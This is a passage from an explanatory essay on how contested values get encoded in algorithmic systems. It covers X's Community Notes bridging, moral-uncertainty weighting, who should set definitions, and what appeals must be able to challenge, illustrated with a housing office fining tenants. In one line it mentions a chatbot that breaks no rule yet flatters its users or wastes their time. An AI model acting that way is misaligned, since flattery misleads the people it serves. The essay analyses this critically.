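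Suppose 85 of 100 raters are in one camp, at position 1, and 15 are in the other, at −1. Let μ be 0.3 and every iᵤ be 0. Everyone in the large camp rates note A 1, and everyone in the small camp rates it 0. In each camp, 80% of raters give note B a 1 and the rest give it a 0. If we leave out some of the real system's adjustments, the formula fits note A with iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, and note B with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. The table applies the thresholds used in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

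| | Share of raters who found it helpful | Majority rule (at least 84%) | iₙ | Bridging (at least 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 85% | Published | 0.2 | Not published |
| Note B | 80% | Not published | 0.5 | Published |

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, but the share of hostile interactions between the camps rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 of the notes and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but in such a small sample a difference of that size could easily be chance. X was also growing and changing in other ways, so the new rule may not explain all of these differences.

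Bridging leaves many notes unpublished. In the data from June 2026 that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, only 10.85% of notes appeared publicly. Some of the rest deserved to fail, but some were accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had not won enough agreement to be published. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system works across languages, cites this figure.

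Reaching agreement also takes time. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimate that a note cuts a post's later reposts by 46.1%. The reduction over the post's whole life is only 11.6%, because most reposts happen before the note appears. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the popular false claims sampled for ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

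The system can also bridge only the divides it represents. X places people on a single line, which mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found another important divide, which they tentatively interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the new divide and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since the model with two divides also gave them little general appeal. But X's model can't show that people on one side of the new divide supported them.

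A small number of active users can also have a lot of influence, even when a rule requires broad agreement. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's published code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. About 3% of the notes on display (4,587 of 152,565) would no longer have been shown. The most active raters were also more politically polarised than the rest. The simulation may overstate the effect, because other people might have rated more if those ten had left.

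The housing office could copy this system and fine only for noise that both musicians and early risers consider harmful. This would protect Ben from a majority that dislikes him. But requiring agreement favours whoever benefits from inaction. When the two groups disagree, the office would do nothing, even for a neighbour kept awake by music that only early risers object to.

### Weighing moral theories and setting limits

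An office may also be unsure which moral theory is right, even if nobody is arguing with it. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that a decision-maker should, where possible, weigh what each theory recommends by her credence, or degree of confidence, in that theory:

expected value of a policy = Σ (credence in a theory) × (value of the policy according to that theory)

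Suppose the office is 80% confident that only the total of the tenants' scores matters, and 20% confident that only the lowest score matters. Fines then get 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 3 = 19.8, support gets 19.6 and warnings get 18.6, so fines rank first by a narrow margin.

The result depends on whether the office uses total or average scores. With three tenants, both rank the policies in the same order, but using averages gives fines 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 and support about 7.3, so support ranks first. This happens because dividing by three shrinks the differences between policies on one theory but not on the other. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that when theories share no common scale, a decision-maker should rescale them so that their values vary equally across the options. This would put fines back in first place here, but adding another policy to the list could change the scaling. The method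 also uses the office's credence in each theory, and Ana may not see why that should determine how she lives.

Instead of ranking the policies, the office could set hard limits and not optimise beyond them. It might promise that no policy will take a tenant below 4 and that nobody will face eviction without a hearing. People with very different ideas of a good life can often agree on such limits. The EU's ban on social scoring is a limit of this kind.

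Laukkonen and colleagues object that a system built only to avoid failures may be merely "not-unsafe". A chatbot could break no rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. In the housing example, doing nothing, sending warnings and paying for support all meet the floor of 4, although support would double Ana's score. This is a serious weakness in a service that exists to help people. It matters less in an authority that can fine them, because Mill's principle gives the authority a reason to leave people alone once nobody is being harmed.

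### Do these methods avoid choosing?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that considering several values at once only postpones the choice between them. A designer can list every compromise that no other option beats on every value, but the system still has to act on one of them. Spizzirri thinks it must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and that asking would take too much labour in a large system.

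The vote with a floor shows what he means. Warnings and support were both acceptable, and the majority chose warnings. Compared with support, warnings left Ana three points worse off and Ben and Chi each one point better off. The vote had the same effect as a rule that two gains of one point outweigh a loss of three, though nobody wrote down such a rule.

A defender of voting can accept this and reply that some weightings are better than others. Tenants can see how the vote works, argue about it and hold another one next year, but they can't easily challenge a weight hidden in code. Asking a person each time is practical in one building, especially if the software sends her only the close cases. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a narrow tool with outside monitoring. He worries mainly about autonomous systems that change the world their values were written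 for. The office's software is a narrow tool, but a reward scheme might still change what Ben values, so the monitoring should cover the definition as well as the results.

Consultation can also come too late to affect the most important choices. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project on inclusive public spaces that he worked on. Community members came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images of public spaces, and the team used majority votes to turn their judgements into training data for an image generator. People often preferred the new model's images to the original's. But many participants had marked two images as equal, and a method that needs a winner for each pair can make little use of that answer. It might mean that the images were equally good,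 that the participant was torn, or that a picture can't show whether a place feels safe.

Mushkani calls the broader problem "ontological flattening", where a system turns a disputed idea into a fixed category that the people affected can't challenge. The housing office would do this if it let tenants vote on how many complaints should lead to a fine, but not on whether to count complaints.

Mushkani accepts that any system has to simplify. He considers a simplification legitimate if its makers limit its use, explain it, record dissent and let affected people ask for changes. He also warns against treating consultation as power. Someone who speaks at a meeting has less power than someone who can stop a release, or whose objection a named official has to answer. These distinctions are useful, although nobody has yet shown that his proposed audit leads to better decisions.

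*Slurry-as-a-Service*, a satire by Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026), takes the complaint further. Its fictional company sells AI that chooses people to grind into food, and adjusts the choice to each community's values. One satisfied customer says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." The company discards complaints as outliers and treats the use of its product as inevitable. In a footnote, Hong and colleagues say that they don't regard all work on alignment as evil. Their point is that treating values as a technical problem can help a harmful system go ahead.

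A fair consultation should include the option of having no system. Some decisions have to be made with or without software, as in Allegheny County, which has fewer homes than homeless people and must choose who gets one. But no shortage forces the housing office to score tenants' behaviour, and Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients asked the city to stop its welfare experiment altogether. Offering the option of no system wouldn't be enough to protect Ana, though, because Ben and Chi would still vote for fines over no policy.

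### Who should set the definition

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an AI system should be judged by whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Even a system that pursues its stated objective perfectly may serve its owner at the expense of the people it affects. On this view, better engineering can't settle whose interests count, and institutions have to keep negotiating the answer.

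Designers often set the definition because nobody else has. They know what the system can measure and can correct a mistake quickly, but the people affected did not choose them and usually can't remove them. AI companies now publish some of their decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, sets out how its models should behave and which rules businesses and users may change. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Outsiders can criticise these documents and compare them with what the models do, which is an improvement on unpublished rules, but the companies still decide what the documents say.

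Anthropic has also asked the public to help set a chatbot's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and was about equally capable. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution for its commercial models. The participants influenced the rules, but the company chose how to run the exercise and what to adopt.

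Legislatures have a stronger claim to authority, since voters can replace legislators and the laws they pass bind every company. But legislators may also disagree. In 2022 the British government's Online Safety Bill would have made the largest platforms state how they treated certain content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers planned to name the categories later, and their provisional list included some kinds of abuse and material promoting self-harm or eating disorders. The bill did not require platforms to remove any of this content, but critics, including members of the governing Conservative Party, feared that platforms would delete lawful speech as a precaution.

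The government withdrew these duties for adults in November 2022. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, called this a backward step. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest platforms to enforce their own terms of service and offer adults tools to filter some kinds of content. It also keeps duties to protect children from some legal material.

Part of the decision about harm therefore moved from Parliament to companies and individual users. But the Act still lists the content that the filters must cover, including material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Lawmakers agreed to let each adult avoid such material after failing to agree on making platforms adopt a policy on it for all adults. People may accept a disputed definition more easily when the rule that depends on it is weaker.

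Courts can protect someone whom a majority would ignore, and they have to give reasons. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect people's privacy. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, often after the harm has happened. It is also better placed to reject a definition than to write a new one, and the judges in The Hague did not tell the government how to define a suspicious claimant.

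Citizens' panels bring together people chosen partly by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. Ireland used one to consider its near-total ban on abortion. The panel of 99 citizens recommended changing the law in 2017, and voters removed the ban from the constitution in a referendum the following year. Panel members have more time to think than most voters and don't have to seek re-election. But 99 people can't claim everyone's consent, and the Irish decision got much of its authority from the referendum. Convening a panel for every change to a noise rule would also be too slow and expensive.

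The people affected know most about what a system does to them. Ana could have told the office at once that a rule about noise after 11 p.m. doesn't account for night workers. But the tenants also disagree with one another, and if they had complete control, Ben and Chi could impose fines on her. Outsiders, such as the taxpayers who fund the building, may also have a stake.

The more a measure can affect people's lives, the more authority the definition behind it should probably have. A designer can reasonably decide when to send a reminder about recycling, but a legislature should authorise and limit fines and evictions before an office imposes them. Tenants could then help define nuisance within those limits, and any tenant who was outvoted could go to court.

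### What an appeal must be able to challenge

Whoever sets the definition, some people will think it is unfair to them. Ben might object to a fine because of the data, the way the office applied its rule, or the definition itself, and each objection requires a reviewer with different powers.

| What Ben challenges | What he might say | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The data | One complaint was about the flat upstairs | Correct the record |
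| The application | The noise was a smoke alarm, which the rule excludes | Cancel the fine |
| The definition | Three complaints don't show that anyone was harmed | Change the rule, or send it to someone who can |

Most appeal systems handle the first two objections better than the third. If the reviewer can only check whether the office followed its rule, Ben will lose whenever the rule itself is the problem. The satire by Hong and colleagues includes such an appeal. A person selected for slurry has ten seconds to object, and in difficult cases a specialist consults the same community values that led to the selection.

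A British case about Universal Credit shows why the distinction matters. Four working mothers challenged the way the benefit system sometimes counted two monthly wages as one month's income. Their wage records were accurate, but in 2019 the High Court ruled that the government had misread its own regulations and so applied them wrongly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had read them correctly. The mothers still won, because the court found it irrational not to change the rule for people in their position. If the judges had been able to check only the data and the application, the mothers would have lost.

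An appeal against the definition also needs a named decision-maker who must respond to it. Mushkani doesn't count a right of appeal as real without one. The office might give that job to a panel of tenants and an outside member, and publish each reply. It should also let people object together, since complaints from twenty night workers would show a fault in the rule that may look like an exception when only one complains.

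If anyone could reopen the definition at any time, tenants would lose the predictability that made a published rule attractive. The office could review the rule once a year and allow earlier challenges only when someone faces a serious penalty. If Ben persuades the panel that three complaints are too few, the office would also have to decide whether to refund other tenants who have already paid £200 under the old rule. Refunds would be expensive, but without them only Ben, who had time to appeal, would get his money back.
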